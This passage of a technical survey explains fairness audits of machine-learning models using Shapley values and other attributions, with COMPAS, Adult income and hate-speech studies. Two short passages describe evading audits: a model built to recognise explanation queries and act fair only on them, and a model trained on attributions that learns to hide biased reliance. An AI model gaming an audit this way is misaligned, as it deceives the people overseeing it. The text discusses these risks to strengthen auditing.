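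A dishonest developer may also be able to make an unfair model pass any of these tests. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that methods which explain a model using only its outputs depend on the cases the auditor submits. A developer could build a model that behaves fairly on those cases and unfairly on real applicants. SHAP and LIME are vulnerable to this because they often query a model with unrealistic combinations of features, which a model can learn to recognise.

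## Dividing a gap between groups among the features

When a model's predictions or errors differ between two groups, an auditor will want to know which features account for the gap. The Shapley value can divide a gap in predictions, recorded outcomes or errors among the features.

### Revealing one feature at a time

Mase, Owen and Seiler introduced a method called cohort Shapley in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). It starts with the average prediction for everyone in the dataset. It then reveals one feature of the person whose prediction needs explaining, keeps only the people who match on that feature, and takes the average again. The feature gets credit for the change. This continues until every feature is known, and each feature's final attribution is its average credit over all possible orders. In the Shapley formula, the value of a set of features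 u for person t is therefore

$$v(u)=\frac{1}{|C_t(u)|}\sum_{i\in C_t(u)}\hat y_i$$

where C_t(u) is the set of people who match person t on every feature in u, and ŷ_i is the prediction for person i.

In the bank example, income and group are unrelated, so cohort Shapley gives the same attributions as before. For a high-income applicant in group B, revealing income first raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.65, the figure for all high-income applicants, and revealing the group then lowers it to 0.5. Averaged over both orders, the attribution to group membership is −0.10 for this applicant and +0.10 for a high-income applicant in group A. For low-income applicants it is zero in both groups, even though they score 0.3 in group B and 0.2 in group A. Revealing that a low-income applicant is in group B lowers the average by 0.05 if it comes first and raises it by 0.05 if it comes second, so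 these cancel out.

The efficiency axiom implies that a group's average attributions add up to the difference between its average prediction and the overall average. An auditor can therefore divide the gap between two groups' average predictions among the features by subtracting one group's average attribution for each feature from the other's. In the bank example, the average attribution for membership is +0.05 in group A and −0.05 in group B, while the average for income is zero in both, so membership accounts for the entire gap of 0.10.

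Cohort Shapley needs only a list of predictions and people's features, not the model itself. The list can contain outcomes or errors instead of predictions, and the features can include an attribute the model doesn't use as an input. The method averages only over data from real people, whereas methods that mix features from different people can create impossible cases. *Variable importance without impossible data* gives the example of someone who graduated from high school before being born.

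However, the method needs enough people with matching feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that when nobody else shares any of a person's feature values, the same matching procedure gives every feature an equal attribution, whatever the model does. This happens because whichever feature comes first leaves only that person and is given all the credit. Grouping ages or incomes into bands avoids this, but the results then depend on the bands.

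### Race and sex in the COMPAS data

Mase and colleagues applied the method to 5,278 Black and white defendants in the Broward County data, counting a COMPAS score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They used five features: race, sex, age (in three bands), prior record (in five bands) and whether the current charge was a felony. Race was not an input to COMPAS.

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white one. Its average attribution was +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for white defendants, on a scale where 1 means the model predicts reoffending and 0 means it does not. The effect was larger among men (+0.072 and −0.112) than among women (+0.045 and −0.065).

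Subtracting the white averages from the Black averages divides three gaps among the five features. The figures are in percentage points.

| | Predicted to reoffend | Recorded as reoffending | Wrongly predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 16.8 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Prior record | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Age | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Felony charge | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sex | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total gap | 24.6 | 13.5 | 6.9 |

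The method attributes about two thirds of the gap in predictions to race, but this does not mean that COMPAS inferred defendants' race and penalised them for it, because the calculation favours race. Once race is known, revealing another feature raises the average prediction for some members of a group and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel out over the whole group. The other features can therefore account for part of the gap only in orders where they come before race. Race comes first in a fifth of the orders, and in those the method attributes the whole gap to it. The method also attributes to race the effect of anything related to race that the other four features leave out, and COMPAS used more information than these data contain.

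Race accounts for twice as many points of the gap in predictions as of the gap in recorded reoffending. Mase and colleagues examine this difference using the residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction. It is 1 for a false negative, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct prediction. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's attribution for the residual is its attribution for the outcome minus its attribution for the prediction. In the updated figures in *Variable importance without impossible data*, race lowers the residual by an average of 3.6 points for Black defendants and raises it by an average of 5.4 points for white defendants. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than predicted, and white defendants reoffended more than predicted.

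The effect of sex was larger still for women. Learning that a defendant was a woman lowered the recorded rate of reoffending by 8.5 points on average but the predicted rate by only 0.2, so the tool took almost no account of women's lower rate. Both race and sex put Black women at a disadvantage, with race lowering their residual by about 3 points and sex by about 8.

The last column of the table understates the racial difference in false positives. Only people who do not reoffend can be false positives, and the share who did not reoffend was smaller among Black defendants. When Mase and colleagues repeated the analysis using only defendants who did not reoffend, they found a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants.

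A Bayesian bootstrap measures the uncertainty in the residual results. It gives each defendant a random weight that averages 1, recalculates the attributions, and repeats the process, here 1,000 times. Race had a statistically significant effect on the residual in both racial groups, and this held for men and women separately. Because no defendant is ever dropped, the same procedure can also give a range for one person's attribution, though individual ranges are much wider.

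The bootstrap shows how much the results might change with a different sample of defendants, but not with a different set of features. This is one reason Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that including a missing variable could change the size of an effect or even reverse its sign. They also want experts in criminal justice to decide which defendants to study, which outcomes matter for fairness and which features to include. The method measures what learning a defendant's race reveals about the score, so it does not establish whether a particular Black defendant would have had a lower score if white.

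### Dividing a gap in true positive rates

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues start from a measure of fairness and divide the gap in two stages. In the first stage, the contributors are the groups themselves. If v is the model's true positive rate divided by that of a random classifier, the Shapley values of men and women are

$$\phi_{\text{men}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})+v(\text{men})-v(\text{women})\bigr],\qquad \phi_{\text{women}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})+v(\text{women})-v(\text{men})\bigr]$$

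The difference between the two groups' values is v(men) − v(women), which is the ordinary gap in true positive rates, rescaled. The first stage therefore adds no information when there are only two groups, but it puts the gap into a form that the second stage can divide. The second stage recalculates the group values for every subset of the features and applies the Shapley formula again, which splits each group's value into one contribution per feature. The same procedure works for false positive rates, selection rates and predictive values.

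A feature widens the gap if it contributes more to the better-served group and narrows it if it contributes more to the other group. To test whether the two contributions differ, the method divides their difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied this to the Adult income data, using a model that combines five classifiers. The test data included 2,862 men and 501 women who earned more than $50,000. We calculate from the reported values that the model identified about 84% of these men and 60% of these women. The table divides this gap among the features. The random classifier has a true positive rate of 50%, so a value of 0.1 corresponds to five percentage points.

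| | Contribution for men | Contribution for women | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | +0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | +0.482 | 0.407 to 0.557 |

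Age and weekly hours helped the model identify high-earning men but not high-earning women. Together they would have produced a gap of about 36 points, but marital status offset 15 of those points because it helped the model more with women. An auditor who removed marital status because it is a proxy for sex might therefore widen the gap. Education had no significant effect on the gap.

To check that the results do not depend on the Shapley formula, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other rules for dividing a total. They count a feature as contributing to unfairness if the difference is significant under at least three of the five rules. It was significant under all five for age and hours, and under four for marital status. This is weaker support than five separate studies would provide, because all five rules were applied to the same model and data, and one rule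 is the average of two others.

### Why the signs matter for the remedy

Two features can contribute equally to a gap but require different remedies. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women. Income adds 20 points to the men's approval rate and 10 to the women's, while marital status adds 5 points for men and subtracts 5 for women. Each feature accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap.

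| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Without the contribution of income | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Without the contribution of marital status | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Reducing the role of income narrows the gap by making both groups worse off, while reducing the role of marital status narrows it by the same amount and approves more women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues argue that someone who wants less inequality, but not at the expense of the disadvantaged group, may prefer the second change. The table shows only the arithmetic, and a model retrained without one of these features could rely more on others that carry similar information.

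The sign of a contribution can also depend on the rule for dividing the total. In the Adult data, the contribution of age for women was −0.006 with the Shapley value, which was not significantly different from zero. It was −0.137 with the equal surplus rule, which gives each feature what it achieves alone plus an equal share of the remainder, and +0.143 with the solidarity rule. Reducing the role of age would therefore seem to help women under one rule and harm them under another. The majority vote doesn't resolve this because it tests only whether the contributions for men and women differ, not their signs.

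Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also repeated the analysis after adjusting the model's predictions with Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds method. The gap was no longer significant, and neither was any feature's contribution to it. But most of the change came from worse results for men. By the same calculation as before, the model identified about 69% of high-earning men, down from 84%, and 66% of high-earning women, up from 60%.

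### Should an unused feature get credit?

Cohort Shapley attributes much of the COMPAS gap to race even though race was not an input. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should do this. The answer affects how the gap is divided in the variation on the bank example where everyone scores 0.5 + 0.3x but only a quarter of group B has a high income. Interventional Shapley values, which ignore the relationships between features, attribute the whole gap of 0.15 in average scores to income. Cohort Shapley attributes half of it, 0.075, to group membership, because membership accounts for the whole gap when it is considered first and none of it when it is considered second, and the method averages the two.

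Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional answer is correct. In their simplest example, a model uses only one of two identical features. Observational Shapley values (the kind that cohort Shapley computes) divide the credit equally between the two, as in the earlier postcode example, even though changing the unused feature would never change the output. Janzing and colleagues regard an explanation as a claim about what causes the algorithm's output, and only the inputs it uses can cause that output.

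Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection in the context of a fairness audit. Even if a model does not use a forbidden feature, an observational explanation could give that feature a large attribution and lead the auditor to believe that the model uses it. In their test on data from 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven all received nonzero attributions.

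Mase and colleagues accept that crediting features the model doesn't use is controversial, and that advising a loan applicant to change one would be pointless. But they consider it essential in fairness audits. A lender can use location to exclude people of a particular race, a practice known as redlining, without recording anyone's race. A method that always gives unused features zero credit would assign race no importance. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, similarly warn that methods which ignore the relationships between features can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

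In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values depend on the model's behaviour in unrealistic cases and observational values depend on which features the auditor decides to list. If the bank's auditor listed monthly income as well as annual income, group membership would come first in a third of the orders instead of half. Its share of the gap would fall from 0.075 to 0.05, even though the scores and the applicants were the same. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about how much group membership matters in the same model.

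One solution is to choose between interventional and observational values according to the purpose of the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The index had zero importance under interventional values, but some under observational values because it is related to features in the model, such as waist size. They suggest that observational values could also expose a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature, although simpler methods such as correlation analysis could do the same. Interventional values worked better for advising people on how to change a decision. In an experiment with a model of loan defaults, setting the features with the highest interventional values to their averages reduced applicants'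 predicted risk far more than setting those with the highest observational values to theirs.

Other papers try to combine the two approaches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the interventional definition but evaluates the model only on realistic cases. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how features affect one another, so a feature can get credit for influencing the prediction through other features. In the bank example, group membership would get credit if it caused lower incomes, but not if the two were only associated. This is closer to what many people mean by the effect of race or sex, but it requires causal knowledge that auditors often lack. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates direct from indirect effects, so a single explanation can show both.

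*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers using Shapley values name the version they compute. In a fairness audit, it makes sense to report both interventional and cohort Shapley values. If group membership has an interventional value of zero but a substantial cohort value, the model does not use membership directly but uses something related to it. The two values cannot show whether the related information is a legitimate reason for the decision, such as income, or a proxy for membership, such as a postcode.

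## When a difference in explanations is evidence of unfairness

Suppose an audit finds that income counts for more in one group's scores than in another's. The conclusion that the model is unfair depends on four premises:

1. The attributions are equally faithful in both groups, meaning that they describe the model's behaviour equally well.
2. The difference comes from the model and not from the groups' inputs.
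3. No real difference in how the feature relates to the outcome justifies it.
4. The difference changes decisions or errors.

Any one of these can be false when the others are true, so an auditor has to check all four.

### Are the attributions equally faithful?

Many explanation methods fit a simple model that imitates the original one, and it may imitate the original more closely for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces the original model's predictions, across groups in four datasets: the Adult income data, the COMPAS records, a survey of US law students who went on to take the bar exam, and data on intensive-care patients. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two simple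 models fitted to the whole dataset. The table gives LIME's results for the neural networks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Groups | Agreement in the worst-explained group, relative to the average | Gap in agreement between groups | Gap in AUC between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | Five racial groups | −21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Adult | Men and women | −6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | Two racial groups | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
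| Intensive care | Men and women | −0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their findings as gaps of up to 7% between subgroups, with disadvantaged groups up to 21% below the average. The 7% appears to refer to AUC. The rate at which explanations agreed with the model differed by 20.6 points between men and women in the Adult data. The men must have had the worse explanations, because they make up about two thirds of the data and so pull the average to within 6.9 points of their own figure. An auditor therefore can't assume that the smaller or poorer group gets the worse explanations.

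SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the prediction by construction. They would add up even if they divided the prediction among the features in a misleading way, so the lack of gaps doesn't show that the explanations are sound. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable.

Unequal fidelity can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the explanation's imitation of it approves 55% and 50%. The imitation is 5 points too low for men and 10 too high for women, so the gap appears to be 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general rule. If E is the imitation, B the original model and ε̄ the average of E − B in a group, then

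$$\text{parity gap of }E-\text{parity gap of }B=\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0$$

Two ways of training better explanations had limited success. A version of LIME that gives extra weight to the cases its first attempt got wrong reduced the AUC gaps for neural networks on three datasets, but not on COMPAS. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. For decision trees, balancing the training data by repeating examples from the smaller groups did little on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care patients. Making the original model fairer also had mixed effects. For a tree that explained the law-student network, the gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, while the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

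Later studies have looked for causes of these gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found that LIME's gaps were larger when the disadvantaged people in the test data only partly resembled those in the training data, and that leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model could also widen them.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used six attribution methods to explain five language models' predictions on sentences about men and women. They compared the explanations for each gender on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and robustness. One measure is how far the model's confidence falls when the words with the highest attributions are removed. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 72.4% showed a significant difference between the genders. In 54.8% the difference was at least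 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers call considerable, though by convention it is a small effect.

The differences persisted in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she", so biased training text cannot be the only cause. But the models' task was to identify the gender in those sentences, so comparing men with women also meant comparing the two possible answers, which the models may recognise in different ways. Differences were less common in COMPAS records that had been rewritten as text, where gender has less influence on the prediction.

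A language model can introduce a further difference between groups when it turns SHAP values into a written explanation for the person affected. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for people who had received unfavourable predictions in lending, employment or education. The smaller models often reversed the direction of an effect when it sounded implausible. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of women but only 26% of men had this much experience, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

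The researchers changed a person's stated group and kept everything else the same, to separate the effect of the group label from that of other facts. Presenting employees in their twenties as older only lowered accuracy from 34% to 32%, so the errors came from the employees' other characteristics, not the age label. The label did affect tone. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about schoolgirls when the prompt described them as boys. However, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the study, had no significant group differences in faithfulness.

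To check this premise, an auditor can measure fidelity separately in each group and test whether changing the features marked as important alters predictions as much as the attributions imply. The overall quality of the explanations matters as well as the gap between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its own measure would score groups equally if their explanations were equally generic and uninformative.

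### Does the difference come from the model or the inputs?

As the example of the bank with a single rule showed, a feature's importance can differ between groups because their inputs differ, even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a model scores everyone with f = 2x. In group A, x is 2 or −2 equally often, and in group B it is 1 or −1 equally often. The average score is zero, so each person's attribution is 2x, and the mean absolute importance of x is 4 in group A and 2 in group B.

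For a linear rule, with each group as its own reference sample, the importance of x in group g is

$$I_g=|w_g|\times\text{mean}\,|x-\bar x_g|$$

where w_g is the weight of x in that group and x̄_g its average. Importance therefore mixes the model's weight with the spread of the inputs, and the two can also cancel out:

| | Rule in A | Rule in B | Spread in A | Spread in B | Importance in A | Importance in B |
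|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | 2x | 2x | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Different rules | x | 2x | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An audit that compares only importances would flag the model that uses one rule for both groups and pass the model that uses two. Dividing each importance by the feature's spread in that group recovers the weights and corrects both mistakes.

This correction works only for linear rules. If a score rises steeply with income at low incomes and levels off at high ones, a poorer group will have a steeper average slope even under the same rule. The auditor then has to compare people with similar feature values, as Wang and colleagues' matched-pair test does. That test returns a p-value, which depends on the number of pairs and does not measure the size of a difference.

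A later paper by the same researchers, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, uses the average distance between the explanations of matched people:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl\lVert e_1^{(i)}-e_2^{(i)}\bigr\rVert_1$$

Here k is the number of pairs, e₁ and e₂ are the two people's lists of attributions, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across features. The researchers designed this as a penalty for training fairer models, but an auditor could report it to show how large the difference in explanations is. They replace SHAP values with gradients, which are faster to compute and measure how quickly the score changes as each feature changes. Under f = 2x the gradient is 2 for everyone, so the distance is zero whatever the groups' inputs.

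When group membership is an input, the auditor can also change it and keep the other inputs fixed, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did. If the importance of income then changes, the model must be treating the groups differently. But passing this test does not show that the model treats the groups alike, because a model that never receives group membership will pass even if it uses postcode as a proxy.

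### Does the outcome justify the difference?

A model may weigh a feature differently in two groups because the feature predicts the outcome differently in each. In the student example, a good model has to treat finance and mathematics differently in the majority and the minority, and the finance rule is unfair because it treats each subject the same way in both groups.

An auditor can check for this by comparing the model's scores with recorded outcomes. The table compares the scores in the bank example with two invented sets of repayment records.

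| Applicants | Score | Repaid, first set | Repaid, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Group A, low income | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, high income | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, low income | 0.3 | 30% | 20% |

The first set bears out the model, because income predicts repayment less well in group B. In the second set, income predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and the model underrates high-income applicants in group B by 30 points. With many features, the auditor can fit the same regression to the scores and to the outcomes:

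$$y=a+bx+cZ+d\,xZ$$

where x is income (+1 if high, −1 if low) and Z is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The coefficient d is the difference between the groups in the weight of income. It is −0.2 for the scores and for the first set of records, but zero for the second. The comparison should use people who were not in the training data, since a model can match its own training records closely without being right about anyone else.

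Lenders often lack the necessary records because they see repayment only from the people they approve. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank would never discover that it underrates group B.

Biased records can also create the difference they seem to justify. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with prior convictions reoffend, compared with 20% of people without them. The police detect 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% of those in group B. The recorded reoffending rates for people with and without prior convictions are then 48% and 16% in group A, and 24% and 8% in group B. Prior convictions appear to add 32 percentage points to the risk in group A but only 16 in group B. A model trained on these records would give prior convictions twice as much weight in group A, and checking it against the same records would not reveal the problem.

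The COMPAS data could have this problem because they record arrests instead of offences. An auditor who cannot observe offences directly can at least calculate how unequal detection would have to be to explain a difference (two to one in this example), then look for outside evidence about policing.

Definitions of fairness that rely on outcomes have the same weakness. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* requires explanations to be consistent across groups for people with the same true label. This sensibly allows groups to have different outcome rates. But if the label is an arrest, people who offended without being caught count as non-offenders.

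Even when the records are accurate, someone has to judge separately from the statistical checks whether a model may use a feature. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier definition that scores a model by the share of people who consider its use of every feature fair. They object that this score depends on which features the model uses and ignores how the model combines them. They argue from their COMPAS experiment that a model can use a sensitive feature and still give similar people similar explanations. Their objection is sound with regard to consistency, but some uses of a protected attribute may be unacceptable however consistent and accurate they are.

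### Does the difference change decisions or errors?

A model may reason differently about two groups without changing anyone's decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get loans, but the model penalises one applicant more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. The survey regards this as unfair in itself and argues that such a model creates incentives that reinforce existing biases.

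That is a reasonable objection to the process, but it does not show that either applicant has lost anything. An auditor can look for a practical effect by varying the applicants' circumstances. If one of them would lose the loan with slightly more debt and the other would not, the difference will affect real applicants close to the threshold.

Equal outcomes do not show that the process is fair. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that bias in a dataset and bias in a model's reasoning can add up or cancel out. A model trained to equalise outcomes on biased data favoured the disadvantaged group in its reasoning. For example, at the bank with a single rule, group B's average score is 0.15 lower because its incomes are lower. Adding 0.15 to every score in group B would equalise the averages by applying a different rule to each group. Whether that is a fair correction or a new unfairness depends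 on why the incomes differ.

Comparing decisions and error rates between the groups is the direct way to check for unfairness. The results for high-disparity subgroups showed that a large difference in importance can accompany either a higher or a lower rate of harmful errors.

### Evidence from hate-speech detection

The most detailed evidence on whether attributions reveal biased predictions comes from models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. These models can wrongly treat the mention of a group as a sign of hatred. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the matched-pair test, studied comments that mention a race, gender or religion. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label the comments, and prompted three chat models (one Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) to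 do the same.

They measured bias in a single prediction by replacing the words that identify a group with words for another group. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, G the set of groups, and x^(g′) the comment rewritten to mention group g′, the individual unfairness is

$$\mathrm{IU}(x)=\left|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\right|$$

For example, suppose a model assigns a 70% probability that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but 50% when the comment mentions Christians instead and 60% when it mentions Jews. The average for the other two groups is 55%, so the individual unfairness is 70 − 55 = 15 points.

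The researchers then used 16 variants of 11 explanation methods to compute an attribution for every word. Each comment's reliance score was the attribution with the largest absolute value among its identity words. If attributions reveal bias, this score should be higher where individual unfairness is higher. The table gives some of the correlations between the two for comments about race.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
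|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete a word and see what changes), absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, signed average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two gradient rows use the same numbers. A language model represents each word as a long list of values, and the gradient has one entry for each value. Averaging the entries lets positive and negative ones cancel, which removes nearly all the information about bias. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations, also did badly. This is a reason not to rely on SHAP for text, though the result may not carry over to models with ten or twenty features, where Shapley values are easier to estimate.

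More faithful methods also did not always detect unfairness better. DecompX scored as the most faithful to BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40, well below that of attention, which scored as much less faithful. The faithfulness tests evaluate the attributions of all the words, whereas this kind of bias depends on only a few of them.

Attributions were nevertheless good at picking out biased predictions. The researchers ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the size of the gradient on identity words and flagged the top half. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other. Asking Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers worked far worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less biased than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 predictions, which had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, but the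 predictions it didn't flag averaged 2.35.

The gradient may succeed partly because it reflects the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain, changing any word tends to have little effect, so both the gradient and the individual unfairness can be small. An auditor should therefore compare this method with flagging the least confident predictions. The test also shows only that large attributions on identity words go with predictions that change when those words change, which is close to what attributions are supposed to measure. It does not show that the flagged predictions are wrong more often for one group.

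The researchers compared different versions of the models, including some modified to reduce bias. They tested whether a group difference in reliance scores on one set of comments predicted a group difference in accuracy, false positives or false negatives on another. It did no better than chance, and neither did the error differences measured on the first set. With at most 500 comments in that set, the differences may have been too unstable to predict, so the result is weak evidence against attributions in particular. But it does mean that an auditor cannot infer unequal error rates from unequal attributions.

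Attributions also failed as a way to choose the fairest model. The researchers ranked the models by their average reliance on identity words, then compared this ranking with the models' individual unfairness on new comments. Measuring individual unfairness on a sample of comments was simpler and ranked the chat-model versions perfectly, and no explanation method consistently matched it. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias change the attributions themselves, so reliance scores could be comparable between predictions by one model but not between models.

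### Attributions as a training signal

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues also used attributions to reduce bias, by adding a penalty for reliance on identity words during training:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term measures errors in labelling comments, the second measures average reliance on identity words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier work chose α for accuracy alone and found that such penalties could leave a model unfair. Here the researchers chose the α that best balanced accuracy and fairness on separate data.

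The penalty consistently reduced the gap in false negative rates between groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effect on other measures varied. The table shows the results for race in BERT using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In each row, the researchers chose the settings for the measure shown. All figures except accuracy are in percentage points.

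| Measure | Before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 79.0% | 78.6% |

The largest gap shrank by three quarters, but two small ones grew. Other explanation methods gave a better overall balance, especially attention and the gradient multiplied by the input.

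Training on attributions can make later audits unreliable, because a model can learn to give sensitive features small attributions while its predictions stay biased. The researchers repeated their detection test on BERT models trained with the penalty. Attention became much less useful for detecting bias, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Occlusion and most measures based on the overall size of gradients still identified the biased predictions. It is therefore safer to audit a model with a different explanation method from the one used to train it.

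The penalty worked best alongside changes to the training data. For race, balancing the data by group and label left an average individual unfairness of 3.05 points, and one version of the penalty alone left 1.47. Together they reduced it to almost zero. Combining the balanced data with another version of the penalty reduced it only to 2.11. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and report only individual unfairness for them. A model that gave every comment the same score would also have zero individual unfairness, so the combined method still needs testing for accuracy and for gaps in error rates.

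## Reweighting training data by group and outcome

In the hate-speech experiments, the attribution penalty worked best on balanced training data. A simple way to balance data is reweighting, which leaves every record as it is but makes some records count more than others. A model learns by reducing its loss, the total of its errors on the training records, and reweighting multiplies each record's error by a weight:

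$$L=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

Here f(x_i) is the prediction for person i, y_i the recorded outcome, ℓ the size of the error and w_i the weight. A record with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two identical records. Weighting works only with learning algorithms that accept weights, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) limits its experiments to those algorithms.

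### Reweighing

The best-known weights come from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, who called their method reweighing. For a person in group s with outcome y, the weight is

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(S=s)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=s,\ Y=y)}$$

The numerator is how often a given combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it does occur. Suppose the training data contain 50 people from each of two groups, with 30 positive outcomes in group A and 10 in group B.

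| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, negative | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Group B, negative | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

Reweighting changes the two groups' positive rates from 60% and 20% to 40% each. Each group's total weight remains 50, and the overall positive rate remains 40%.

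The weights also determine how the predictions will change. If the model has group membership as an input and fits the weighted data exactly, the odds of a positive outcome for every member of group g are multiplied by

$$\frac{w(g,1)}{w(g,0)}=\frac{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}{P(Y=1\mid g)/P(Y=0\mid g)}$$

This factor is 0.44 in group A and 2.67 in group B. For a person with a 90% chance of a positive outcome, the model would predict 80% if they were in group A and 96% if they were in group B. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, express the same result for logistic regression as a shift in the log odds. On that scale, reweighing moves everyone in a group by the same amount, whatever their other features.

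### Weights based only on subgroup size

Another common scheme makes each weight inversely proportional to the number of records with that combination of group and outcome. In the example, the weights would be 0.83 for positive and 1.25 for negative records in group A, and 2.5 and 0.625 in group B, so that each combination has a total weight of 25. The positive rates are again equal, but at 50% instead of 40%, which pushes the model towards more positive predictions overall. This scheme also gives every group the same total weight, whereas reweighing would give a group that makes up a tenth of the data only a tenth of the weight.

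*Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) tested inverse-size weights on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The model predicted whether a face was labelled "attractive". Adding the weights reduced the average gap in accuracy between men and women with the same label from 13.3 points to 4.2, while overall accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.6%. Hwang did not compare these weights with reweighing, so the experiment does not show which scheme is better.

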